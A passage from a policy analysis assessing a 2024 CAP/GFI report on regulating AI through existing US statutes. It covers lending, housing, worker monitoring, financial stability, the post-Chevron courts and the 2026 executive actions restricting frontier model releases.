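In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize enforcement based on disparate impact, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. A student wrongly flagged by the detector could still complain if the school ignored the detector's results for students of one race, or knew about the disparity and wanted it, but those cases are much harder to prove. Disability law is less vulnerable to these changes because a school's duty to make reasonable accommodations does not depend on comparing groups.

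The Education Department also used Title VI guidance for a very different purpose, mainly to target diversity programs. In February 2025 it issued a letter restating what the law forbids, and in April it required state education agencies to certify compliance to keep their funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Education Department's DEI Certification Requirement for Schools* (2026). A federal court in Maryland struck down both measures in August 2025.

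In housing, the Center for American Progress and GFI were concerned that tenant screening, credit scoring and digital marketing use data from a segregated market. They asked the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to update its advertising guidelines to cover algorithms that steer housing ads away from protected groups, and to state that companies supplying the ad software are liable. The Justice Department had settled such a case with Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022, and HUD had issued separate guidance on digital advertising weeks before the report. The proposal was therefore modest, since it would bring the older guidelines into line with the new guidance.

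HUD has since taken the opposite approach, proposing in January 2026 to remove its disparate-impact regulations. Removing them would not stop tenants and fair housing groups from suing over disparate impact, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims.

The proposal that came closest to full adoption concerns automated valuation models, which estimate a home's value from data on sales and properties. A low estimate can lead a lender to reject a mortgage application, and errors may differ by race if the model was trained on biased appraisals. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to set quality standards for these models. Six agencies proposed a rule in June 2023, as the CFPB's *Algorithms, artificial intelligence, and fairness in home appraisals* explains. CAP and GFI asked the agencies to finalize the rule and to cover nonbank lenders, which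 made more than half of residential real estate loans in 2022.

The agencies announced the final rule, which covers nonbank lenders, in July 2024, and it took effect on October 1, 2025. Lenders must have policies to ensure confidence in the estimates, prevent data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with nondiscrimination law. The first four requirements come from Dodd-Frank, and the agencies added the fifth under their power to include other factors. The agencies had worked on the rule for a year and announced it only a month after the report, so the report can hardly have caused it. Industry groups accepted the general idea, and those RISMedia interviewed mostly agreed that the models needed quality control.

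But the agencies left out the stricter requirements CAP and GFI had wanted: specific minimum standards for each goal, disclosure to customers, and a right to ask for a valuation by a person or a different model. The final rule lets each lender design its own controls and sets no test for bias. The duty to comply with nondiscrimination law is also weaker in practice when the agencies enforcing that law stop looking for disparate impact.

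### Workplace surveillance as credit reporting

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, best known for giving people the right to see and correct their credit files, also covers reports used for "employment purposes," including promotion, reassignment and retention. The Center for American Progress and GFI propose that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) treat makers of ESAM software as credit reporting agencies. An employer would then have to show a worker the report before firing her because of it, and she could dispute errors, such as a productivity score that counted her medical leave as idle time.

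Applying the Fair Credit Reporting Act is one of the report's cleverest uses of an old law, but the act does not cover every system. It applies to companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to third parties. A company that gathers data from many employers and sells a score on each worker fits that description well. A company whose software analyzes one employer's data for that employer is a harder case, because it can argue that no report goes to a third party. CAP and GFI write of firms that "mine data provided by employers," which could mean either kind of company. An employer that builds its own software is outside the act.

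The CFPB adopted much of the idea on October 24, 2024, when it told employers in *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* that the act often covers dossiers and scores they obtain from third parties. The report's proposal was broader and would have covered ESAM companies as a class. The CFPB said that employers using these dossiers or scores must get workers' consent, tell them when one leads to a decision against them, and respect their right to dispute it.

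The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, less than seven months after issuing it, along with many other guidance documents. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the bureau did so because many of the documents conflicted with the statutes and imposed burdens without public comment. The bureau said it might reinstate some after review but would not enforce them in the meantime. The same week, in *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), the CFPB withdrew a proposed rule that would have applied the act to more companies that trade in personal data.

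The withdrawal did not change the act, which also lets individuals sue. In January 2026, job applicants brought a credit reporting case against Eightfold, which makes AI hiring software. Testimony posted by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats cites the case. A court could adopt the bureau's former interpretation without the bureau's help, but workers would have to find out about their scores before they could sue.

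### Loans that someone can explain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and gives rejected applicants a right to know the reasons. In 2023, before the report came out, the CFPB told lenders that they must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit even when AI was involved, as Brookings recounts. The Center for American Progress and GFI would also require lenders to review their models periodically for bias and explainability, let examiners see the source code, and employ people who understand AI. Lenders could not use a credit score from another company if the AI behind it could not be explained.

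CAP and GFI want models to be explainable "to expert and lay audiences," a phrase they repeat for credit bureaus, banks, brokers and futures firms. This standard is demanding because an expert needs to check how the model works, which may involve hundreds of variables whose effects depend on one another, while a loan applicant needs to know why the bank refused her and what she could change.

Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant with low savings and irregular deposits. These facts tend to go together, and common methods for explaining a model's output may give them different weights, even for the same model and score. The explanation the applicant receives then depends partly on which method the lender chose. A full account of the calculation would satisfy an expert, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it.

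Current law requires less than the CAP proposal. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a lender must give the main reasons for an adverse decision but need not describe how or why each factor counted against the applicant. OMB was also more lenient with federal agencies, accepting in M-24-10 that exact explanations "may not be technically feasible," a passage the financial chapter quotes. Read literally, the proposal would hold a small lender to a higher standard than federal agencies must meet. It would be more workable if the CFPB defined separate tests, such as technical documents for examiners and accurate, usable reasons for applicants. A strict version might push lenders toward simpler models, but that would not necessarily be bad, since simple models often predict nearly as well on ordinary credit data.

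The ban on unexplainable outside scores has a reasonable legal basis. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act regulates lenders, not the companies that sell them scores, but it lets the CFPB write rules to prevent evasion. Without such a rule, a lender could avoid explaining its decisions by buying them from someone else. For credit bureaus, CAP and GFI propose using the Fair Credit Reporting Act to require that a human reinvestigate information that consumers dispute. They note that a general explanation of the model would not be enough, because the reviewer has to trace the individual data behind a score.

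A model can be explainable and still unfair. For example, a lender could explain that its model favors applicants from certain zip codes, and the model could still exclude most Black applicants. The proposed bias reviews address this problem, but they rely on CAP and GFI's reading that lending decisions with a disparate impact violate the act. The CFPB's regulations had long supported that reading, but the Supreme Court had never ruled on it.

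The Comptroller of the Currency stopped examining banks for disparate impact in July 2025, and in November the CFPB proposed a rule under which the act would not cover it. The duty to give reasons is harder for regulators to remove because Congress wrote it into the statute. States can also act under their own laws. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over claims that included unfair effects of its AI underwriting.

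The chapter similarly proposes that AI recommendations from brokers and investment advisers be explainable and in the client's best interest. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive analytics, such as an app that nudges customers toward trades that earn the broker more. CAP and GFI used it as a model for their own proposal on retirement advice. The commission withdrew the proposed rule in June 2025. The commission's existing duties for brokers and advisers still apply, whether a person or a program makes the recommendation.

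### AI companies as financial market utilities

If most large banks and traders came to depend on the same AI model, one failure could hit all of them at once. Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said in March 2024 that he would be surprised if a financial crisis in the next 10 or 20 years did not involve overreliance on a single model or dataset. The Center for American Progress (CAP) and GFI propose that the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the treasury secretary, designate the providers of such widely used models, and then the cloud companies that run them, as systemically important "financial market utilities." Designation brings stricter risk standards and federal supervision. CAP and GFI would use it only if AI use grows enough to justify it.

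"Taking Further Agency Action on AI" acknowledges that this "may appear incongruous at first glance," since AI providers do not process payments or settle trades. But it argues that a provider could still meet the two tests in the council's rules. The first is whether its failure could spread serious liquidity or credit problems, and the second is whether those problems could threaten the financial system.

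This skips the statutory definition of a financial market utility. Dodd-Frank defines one, at 12 U.S.C. § 5462, as a person who "manages or operates a multilateral system for the purpose of transferring, clearing, or settling" financial transactions. The council can designate only companies that fit this definition, and it uses the two tests to decide which of those are important enough. An AI company that sells forecasting software to 20 banks is not a financial market utility, however dangerous its failure would be, because it does not run a system through which the banks settle transactions with one another.

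The council can also designate a payment, clearing or settlement *activity*, but this does not make the argument work. The statute covers only activities that financial institutions carry out to help complete transactions, and it excludes quotation, order entry, negotiation and "other pre-trade activity or execution activity." Two of the report's three examples, market makers and high-frequency traders using AI to trade, seem clearly excluded. The third, a broker using AI to manage its funding, is closer to qualifying, because settlement activities may include managing the risks of continuing transactions. Even then, the designation would most naturally apply to the brokers, not to their software supplier.

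The argument for designating cloud companies is even weaker, since it depends on first designating the AI companies that use them. An AI company that ran its own network for settling payments between banks would qualify, but because of the network rather than its AI.

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which is not among the 11 authorities the chapter covers, was a better legal basis. It lets the federal banking agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and they have used it to examine technology suppliers. It would not cover every trading firm, and the credit union regulator has no equivalent power. GAO found in 2025 that this regulator's tools for overseeing AI were limited, partly because it lacks that power. Congress would have to act to close the gap.

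CAP and GFI also propose ways to reduce the danger without designating anyone. They would require banks to hold enough capital and liquid assets to survive if AI systems moved many corporate deposits at once. Such a requirement is a normal use of banking law. They would also require banks to be able to switch AI suppliers, and suggest that regulators ensure there are at least five. But bank regulators cannot create suppliers, and five products built on the same model could fail together.

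The council has shown little interest in designation, which requires a two-thirds vote that includes the treasury secretary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*, the same eight utilities have held the status since 2012. CAP and GFI submitted their financial proposals to the Treasury again in August 2024, according to the Center for American Progress' *CAP and GFI Comment Recommends Federal Agencies Use Existing Authority*. Under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the council has set up an AI working group and a series of meetings with banks and technology companies. The U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* describes their aim as "scaling innovation while preserving safety and soundness." In July 2026, the council heard about four of these meetings, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Readout* (2026).

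## Objections to regulating AI without new legislation

On the day the report came out, Axios objected that agencies were short of staff and money, and that a future Republican administration could undo whatever they did about AI. Critics raised three other objections to Biden's 2023 order or to federal regulation in general, and these also apply to parts of the report.

### Courts after Chevron

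The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, by six votes to three, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A 1976 law let the National Marine Fisheries Service put observers on fishing boats, but it required only some boats to pay for them, such as foreign boats and those off Alaska. When the agency decided to charge other American boats too, a group of operators sued. An appeals court ruled for the agency under *Chevron* because it considered the law ambiguous and the agency's reading reasonable.

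The Supreme Court held that even an ambiguous statute has a best reading, and that judges must find it for themselves. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law when they review an agency's actions.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply old statutes to machine learning. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chevron Decision Will Impact Privacy and AI Regulations* points out that laws on fast-changing technology must be flexible, so some ambiguity is inevitable. At oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan said that on AI, Congress "can hardly see a week in the future."

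The Center for American Progress and GFI had expected the ruling, and rightly argued that it would make close analysis of statutes more important than ever. But they admitted that they had not analyzed the litigation risk of each recommendation, though they called such analysis "a necessary precursor to action." An agency lawyer choosing among 80 proposals would want to know early on which ones could survive in court. The report's analysis of statutes is also not always close. Its argument for designating AI companies as financial market utilities omits the statute's definition of that term, which is where a court would start.

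Still, many of the proposals never depended on Chevron. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, in *After Chevron*, describe several things that the ruling left alone:

- **Clear grants of power.** An agency needs no deference when Congress plainly gave it the power, as with the Labor Department's authority over pay records.
- **Delegated discretion.** If a statute tells an agency to do what is "appropriate," courts set the outer limits, but the agency chooses what to do within them. OSHA's power to set "reasonably necessary or appropriate" safety standards is probably of this kind.
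- **Findings of fact.** Courts still review these lightly, which would help OSHA if it found that monitoring software creates a significant risk.
- **Earlier decisions.** A court cannot throw out a precedent just because it relied on Chevron.

Courts also still give some weight to an agency's interpretation of a law, especially if it is longstanding and consistent. That would add little support to the proposal to treat makers of worker-monitoring software as credit reporting agencies, because the CFPB adopted a version of that interpretation and soon dropped it.

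Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional that the ruling's effect would take years to appear and might be smaller than some expected. He noted that the Supreme Court had not used Chevron to decide a case since 2016 and that the ruling applied only to future decisions. His argument may understate the change, because lower courts had kept using Chevron, as the appeals court did in the fishing case. Ball also expected judges to interpret the same laws differently, which would matter to a bank or employer operating in many states.

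The loss of deference affects deregulation too. Ball mentions that the Federal Communications Commission relied on Chevron both to impose net neutrality rules on internet providers and to remove them. If the CFPB now wants to say that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, it will have to persuade a court that this is the best reading.

The major questions doctrine is probably a bigger threat than *Loper Bright* to the most ambitious proposals in the White House chapter, because courts can use it to rule against an agency even when the agency's reading of the statute is plausible. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that a series of rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

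Congress could answer some of these objections by giving agencies clearer powers. Ball thinks it could also write Chevron deference into a statute, since the Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, not the Constitution. Bamberger and colleagues doubt that Congress could do this, because they think the opinion suggests that it cannot take the final say on legal questions away from judges.

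### Whether to wait for Congress

Opponents of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI argued that he was doing Congress's job. Three of them made this case in March 2024, three months before the report, at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing titled *White House Overreach on AI*. They objected particularly to the order's use of the Defense Production Act.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, also objected to the order's language on algorithmic discrimination and its encouragement of the Federal Trade Commission. He thought this could lead to a new regulatory regime that Congress had never authorized. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute said the order moved the country toward a European approach, in which companies need permission to innovate, while Congress was still debating what to do. She warned that agencies seldom give power back.

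Neil Chilson also objected that the order defined AI so broadly that it covered insurance models, content moderation and ordinary business software. The objection applies to the report too, because CAP and GFI use the same definition. A rule that relied on it could require testing and monitoring of programs that employers and lenders have used for decades without much trouble. An agency could avoid this by limiting the rule to particular uses, as many of the report's proposals do.

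Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, replied that the administration had used the Defense Production Act because Congress had not acted. "Congress just needs to act and legislate," she told the subcommittee. CAP and GFI also called new AI legislation vital, but they did not expect it soon because Congress had done little about technology in 30 years apart from passing the law that could ban TikTok.

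"Taking Further Agency Action on AI" was right that new legislation would take a while. On July 23, 2026, more than two years later, House members were still introducing competing bills on emergency authority over the most advanced models, according to Mint Research (2026). One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would put the Commerce Department in charge of oversight. But Congress's failure to act does not give the president any more legal power. If the Defense Production Act does not already authorize a safety reporting system, a stalled bill does not change that.

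A better reply is that Congress has already acted on many of these problems. It banned discrimination in lending in the 1970s and made no exception for lenders that use software. The order's critics largely accepted this. Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said that many laws already applied to uses of AI, including antidiscrimination and consumer protection laws. Thierer wanted Congress to build on existing powers, sector by sector, instead of creating a new system for AI.

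The two sides therefore disagreed more about how far the approach could go than about the approach itself. Thierer would probably have objected to much of what CAP and GFI wanted on bias, but hardly to applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to an AI lender. His argument is much stronger against the emergency powers and the expanded duty to report. CAP and GFI also point out that studying existing laws carefully can show Congress where it needs to write new ones, so the report is useful even to someone who would prefer to wait.

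### What the next president can undo

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office, seven months after Axios warned that a Republican administration could roll the work back. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explains that the revocation did not by itself cancel agencies' actions under the order. Three days after the revocation, Trump issued a second order that began a review of those actions and required OMB to revise M-24-10.

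OMB replaced M-24-10 on April 3, 2025, with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). Under the new memo, agencies must adopt AI faster and cut bureaucracy, but many of M-24-10's safeguards remain. The memo merges safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI." Agencies must still test these systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and let people intervene. They must stop using a system if they cannot adequately reduce its risks. They also keep their chief AI officers, whom at least 57 agencies had appointed by July 2024.

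Some protections did get weaker. OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to comply, 16 months after the original deadline, and its new list of high-impact uses leaves out election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. When Brookings describes the practices that survived, it does not mention M-24-10's separate checks for discrimination. But agencies must now publicly disclose any waivers they grant.

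One reason for the continuity is that, according to a footnote in M-25-21, the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue such a memo. The act did not dictate all the safeguards, but OMB had to replace M-24-10 with something. President Trump had also signed an order on trustworthy government AI in 2020, so his officials were partly revising their own earlier policy.

This suggests that a policy lasts longer when a statute requires it and both parties accept it. Whether an agency issues it as a rule or as guidance also matters. The CFPB's guidance on worker scores did not last, while the rule on automated home valuation took effect under President Trump. But Dodd-Frank specifically required the valuation rule, and industry offered little opposition, so the comparison does not show that it survived because it was a rule. Rules can also be undone, as OSHA's ergonomics standard and the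 Title VI regulations on disparate impact were.

The bigger difficulty was that President Biden's term had only seven months left. In that time, agencies could have issued a good deal of guidance but few of the binding rules in the report, least of all an OSHA standard. Most of the proposals that could be ready soonest were also the easiest to withdraw. CAP and GFI could reply that a later administration can still use the statutes, and that states and private plaintiffs can enforce some of them in the meantime. That is a good reason to write down the legal arguments, but it does little for people whom algorithms treat unfairly this year.

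### Too few experts, and gaps in the law

Later evidence supports Axios' other warning, that agencies were already understaffed and overworked. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting federal AI requirements. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations. The requirements mostly concerned the government's own management of AI, which should be easier than regulating a bank's lending model or a warehouse's monitoring software.

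Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked at the problem in more detail for aviation in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, published a month after the CAP and GFI report. Their method was to pick an industry, list how it might use AI, find the agency in charge and check whether that agency's powers covered each use. They thanked two of the CAP report's authors, Adam Conner and Will Dobbs-Allsopp, for feedback, so their support for the approach was not entirely independent.

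The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had the legal power to regulate AI in the cockpit, because it licenses pilots and certifies aircraft, including everything installed in them. Its procedures were less ready for AI. Under the FAA's software checks, the same input must give the same result every time, and testers must trace each function back to a written requirement. Both are hard to do with a machine-learning system. The FAA also did not seem to employ the experts it would need to write new procedures, and there were no agreed standards for testing whether AI systems were safe.

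CSET still favors existing powers, at least in the near term. A new AI agency would take years to fund and staff, and it would compete for the same scarce experts. Corrigan and colleagues also think it is easier to teach aviation experts about AI than AI experts about every industry. After *Loper Bright*, Corrigan and Daniels added in CFR's *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI* that agencies using established powers avoid spending limited resources on new regulatory systems that companies may challenge in court. CSET's case is a reasonable answer to the staffing objection, since new legislation would not produce experts either unless Congress also paid for them.

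Corrigan and colleagues do not answer the objection that existing law leaves some AI systems uncovered. They acknowledge that some systems, such as general-purpose chatbots, may not fall under any particular agency, and they leave room for new laws to cover them. Nearly all the statutes in the CAP report have the same limit, because they apply when someone uses AI to make a loan, screen a tenant or manage a worker. They do little to regulate how a developer builds a model or whether it should release one.

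In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. Banking regulators could tell banks to improve their defenses, and the Labor Department could act if an employer misused the model. But the report's chapters on labor, education, housing and finance offer no good way to inspect such a model before release, or to stop its developer from releasing it. The Defense Production Act might have given the government information about the model. The report's theory for going further, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, is one of its weakest.

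CAP and GFI did not claim to cover everything, and they said Congress would have to pass new laws. But their case for using existing powers is much stronger for harms that agencies already know how to regulate than for dangers that come from the model itself.

### Government by informal pressure

Ball feared in 2024 that *Loper Bright* could encourage more regulation by email, a worry he also had about the Defense Production Act. He called this outcome "undoubtedly worse than Chevron." If courts became stricter about formal rules, agencies might rely more on private requests, which are harder to challenge. Days before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court had dismissed a case about officials who asked social media companies to censor posts, because none of the plaintiffs had standing.

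In June 2026, President Trump, who had promised less regulation of AI, signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers would give the government access to these models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified process that assessed their hacking abilities. A group of "trusted partners" would get early access after the government, but the order did not define who they were or how long their early access would last.

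The order said it did not authorize mandatory licensing. It also cited no statute that could have supported licensing, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026).

On June 12, less than two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, and they returned on July 1. Commerce used its export rules, which let it require a single company, by confidential written notice, to get a license before exporting something.

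The legal basis was doubtful, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But a person who asks Fable a question gets only an answer, not the model's weights or code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

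Commerce's best argument is that a rival can send a model many questions and train a copy on the answers. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner a finished program is not an export of this kind, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct its source code. Commerce also cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries, but its letter covered foreigners from every country.

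OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On June 26 it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider release. The episode was much like Ball's example of a model held back until after an election, though the reason was different.

His prediction that only the AI company could sue was less accurate, or at least incomplete. On June 23, Legion Legaltech challenged the Commerce order in federal court. Unlike a polite request to OpenAI, though, a formal letter gives a plaintiff something to challenge in court.

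Ball came to support voluntary review. The James Madison Institute reports that in 2026 he and Kevin Frazier proposed that companies give a Commerce Department testing center access to models with new capabilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new law, and Anthropic and OpenAI had allowed such tests since 2024. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also saw value in the June order because the order's benchmark could measure when a model had become dangerous, which gave model review a firmer basis than Biden's order had. These are good arguments for testing but weaker ones for the whole arrangement, because a company may not feel free to refuse review after seeing the government take a competitor's models off the market.

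CAP and GFI did not propose the pre-release reviews or the export controls. Most of their proposals would either go through public rulemaking and could be challenged in court, or be issued as public guidance. For emergencies, they wanted the White House to write down in advance what would trigger a response. This might have avoided one criticism in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, that Commerce acted without a formal testing process or any agreed threshold for danger.

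The objection still partly applies to the report, however. It favored wider demands for information under the Defense Production Act, which would have meant more of the private contact that worried Ball. It also suggested using IEEPA to stop transactions involving a dangerous American model. The Harvard Law Review essay discusses IEEPA as another possible basis for the June restrictions and argues that it is even weaker than the export rules, partly because it exempts informational materials. CAP and GFI had looked for ways to stretch old statutes to cover AI developers, and two years later an administration they opposed was doing the same with a different statute.

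Conner, who co-wrote the report, has since become a prominent critic of this approach. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, August 2026), he argued that the June order, the Anthropic letter and the limits on GPT-5.6 together amounted to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. He thought OpenAI had agreed to the government's request partly because of what had happened to Anthropic, an inference that the timing makes plausible. He also worried that a president could secretly give political allies early access to a model, or hold back a competitor of a company the president's family had invested in.

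The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026) wrote in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

In the August article, Conner conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. CAP had written earlier that the executive branch might need to act against a model that threatened national security. Conner now wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overrule the president. These limits would apply whatever legal authority the president used, including the emergency powers that Conner and his coauthors recommended exploring in 2024.
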